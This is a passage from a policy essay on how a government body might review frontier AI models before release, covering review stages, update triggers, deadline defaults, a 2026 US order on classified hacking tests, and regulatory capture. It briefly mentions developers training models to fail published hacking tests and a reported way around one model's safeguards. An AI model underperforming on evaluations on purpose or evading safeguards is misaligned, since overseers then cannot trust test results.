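| 7. Reasoned decision | The body approves, refuses or sets conditions, and publishes its reasons without the secrets | It allows the restricted version and names the attack that a public version must withstand |
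| 8. Appeal | Experts who took no part in the review look at the dispute, and then a court can | The developer argues that the attack was unrealistic |
| 9. Reopening | The body reviews the affected parts again after a material change or an incident | The developer connects new laboratory software, so the biology review reopens |

Besides saving paperwork, the completeness check would discourage developers from filing too early. An AI developer in a hurry to release a model would be tempted to file before finishing its tests, as NuScale did, but it would gain nothing by doing so if the review period couldn't start until the evidence was ready.

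The developer's reply lets reviewers correct their errors before anyone acts on them. Anthropic's answers led METR to drop several of its criticisms, and a government reviewer will sometimes be wrong too. In the final decision, the reviewers should explain why they dropped any finding, so outsiders can tell whether new evidence or pressure changed their minds.

American law may restrict laws that require a developer to prove its model safe. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide promptly, get the matter before a court quickly and bear the burden of justifying a ban. If courts treat a model's code or answers as protected speech, requiring the developer to prove safety could violate the same rule. A legislature could reduce this risk by regulating dangerous functions, such as helping an agent break into computers, and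 not judging the opinions a model expresses.

### When models change every few weeks

A full review of every update would be impossible, but so would a single review that lasted for years. The answer depends on what changed. A new full review makes sense when a developer:

- finishes a substantially larger training run, or sees a large jump in a hazardous ability
- gives the model new tools, more time to think or more freedom to act alone
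- weakens a safeguard or publishes the weights
- starts using a new model widely inside the company
- has an incident that contradicts an assumption in its safety case

For smaller updates, the developer could file a short notice and rerun a fixed set of tests. If each of twelve developers made an update every two weeks and a reviewer spent 20 hours checking each one, the work would take only 6,240 hours a year, or between three and four full-time staff. But developers would have a reason to call a large change small, so officials should test some of the "small" updates at random.

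The FDA also lets the maker of a medical device that uses AI submit a plan for future changes along with the device. If the agency approves the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed tests and limits. An AI developer could similarly get advance permission to retrain a coding model weekly. The permission would lapse if the model scored above an agreed level on a hacking test.

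### What happens when the deadline passes

When the government misses a review deadline, the Gottheimer and Lawler bill and OpenAI's blueprint let the developer release its model, which puts the risk on the public. If the law instead held every model back until officials finished, an understaffed agency could block releases across the industry without finding anything wrong.

Deadlines can also affect the quality of a decision. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to develop serious safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. Even so, a reviewer who still has an unanswered question a few days before a deadline is under pressure to drop it.

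The default could depend on the evidence so far. If a model was well below every capability threshold, the developer could release it when the deadline passed. If it had reached a threshold, the hold would continue for one limited extension, after which the agency would have to persuade a court to prolong it. The review period would pause while the agency waited for an answer from the developer. A small, monitored release might be a reasonable compromise for some models, though not for models with open weights.

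### American testing with unpublished criteria

The United States has begun reviewing models before release without settling most of these matters in public. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order doesn't provide for a test of biological risks or loss of control. CAISI examines those under separate voluntary agreements, and it had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time it signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

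A participating developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it early to other "trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and the final order contains no criteria for selecting partners, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). The order also states that this part of it cannot be used to create compulsory licensing.

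Officials finished the detailed framework by their deadline of 1 August. But the administration wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Three days later, officials went through a draft with Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and some smaller companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

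The best-known delays came before the framework existed. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the trigger was apparently a warning from Amazon about a way around the model's safeguards, and that the decision was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned.

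Two weeks after the export controls, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model more widely on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI had good reason to agree because it had just seen the government withdraw a rival's models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, therefore calls the scheme voluntary "in name only". Critics on the right, including the former White House adviser who writes Hyperdimensional, hold much the same view.

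The legal basis is also shaky. An essay for the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that export control law fits released models poorly. One possible route, a control category covering model weights, depended on a rule the Commerce Department rescinded in May 2025. An article in Just Security says a compulsory permit scheme would need either a new act of Congress or authority from an existing law, which the June order doesn't invoke.

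There is a good case for keeping parts of the review secret. If the NSA published its hacking tasks, developers could train their models to fail them, and attackers might learn from them. But the government can keep the tasks secret and still publish the subjects tested, the time allowed, the possible results and how to appeal. Developers outside the meetings can't prepare for the review without knowing these basic rules. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, while the big companies have read the rules.

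The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models it covers, who may read it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could limit which models AISI can test. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces express one critic's view.

The White House has announced that the six AI companies in its separate accord agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Those auditors would work for the companies, so this doesn't resolve the questions about the government's own tests.

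### Regulatory capture

A captured regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it to their own advantage, for example to keep out competitors. Capture can happen without bribery, because an examiner who works beside a company's engineers every day may come to share their assumptions and may find it unpleasant to keep telling them they are wrong.

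ARI would model its examiners on the Federal Reserve's standing teams. In 2009, David Beim, a finance professor, examined how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised banks before the financial crisis and found that its staff had been too deferential to them. The simplest remedy is to rotate staff, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long limited how many years its resident inspectors spend at one plant. AI examiners might need to move every two years or so, with at least one colleague staying to pass on what the team has learned.

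#### Hiring from the developers

Many of the best candidates work for the companies they would review. Refusing to hire any of them would leave the body short of skills, but some might go easy on a former or future employer. In a 2018 study, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found evidence of leniency toward future employers among American patent examiners, who granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Reviewing patents is very different from reviewing AI safety, but the incentive is similar.

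New staff could sell their shares and stay out of decisions about their former employer for a year or two. Those who leave could wait before joining a company they had reviewed, and be paid during the wait so that the rule doesn't deter applicants. Burns had already given up his Anthropic stock when the White House removed him, reportedly because of his connection to the company. His case suggests that strict conflict-of-interest rules won't protect an official if politicians distrust his old employer, and it may discourage other researchers from applying.

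#### Fees from the companies

Industry fees can free a regulator from annual budget fights. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and fees pay for much of the FDA's drug reviews. But Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years, after the FDA negotiates with the industry, and this gives companies a say in how quickly the agency works.

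A fixed levy would be safer than a charge for each approval, because the body would get the same amount whether it approved or rejected a model. In the high case above, $154 million split equally among twelve developers would be about $12.8 million each, a heavy burden for the smallest. Congress could instead set each company's share by its spending on training, and the public budget could cover part of the cost, as Stein and colleagues recommend.

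#### Pressure from politicians

Pressure can also come from the government. CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Its staff report informally to the White House, and some critics fear this could lead officials to alter or soften the center's findings to please technology companies. Others think that closer contact with the president could bring it more attention and money, the Associated Press reports. Both could happen, since a center with $10 million a year would struggle to resist pressure from whoever might increase its budget.

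Choosing trusted partners in secret also allows favouritism. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which a president gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuses it to the other. It offers no evidence that anyone has tried this. Published criteria would make such a choice much easier to challenge.

Under the June order, the NSA director sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, and having the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money and already have secure buildings and technical staff. But many depend on defence contracts,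 so they would find it easier to resist pressure from a developer than from the Pentagon.

Congress could also make the testing centre's position more secure. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to establish it in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill became law, Congress would still have to provide the money in a spending bill.

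Protecting the director from dismissal would be harder. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress couldn't stop a president from firing the single head of a powerful agency at will. An American review body would therefore need safeguards that still work if its director is fired. The law could require the body to publish its decisions on time, record every contact with the White House about a pending review, and send Congress an unredacted copy of any finding that a political superior overruled.
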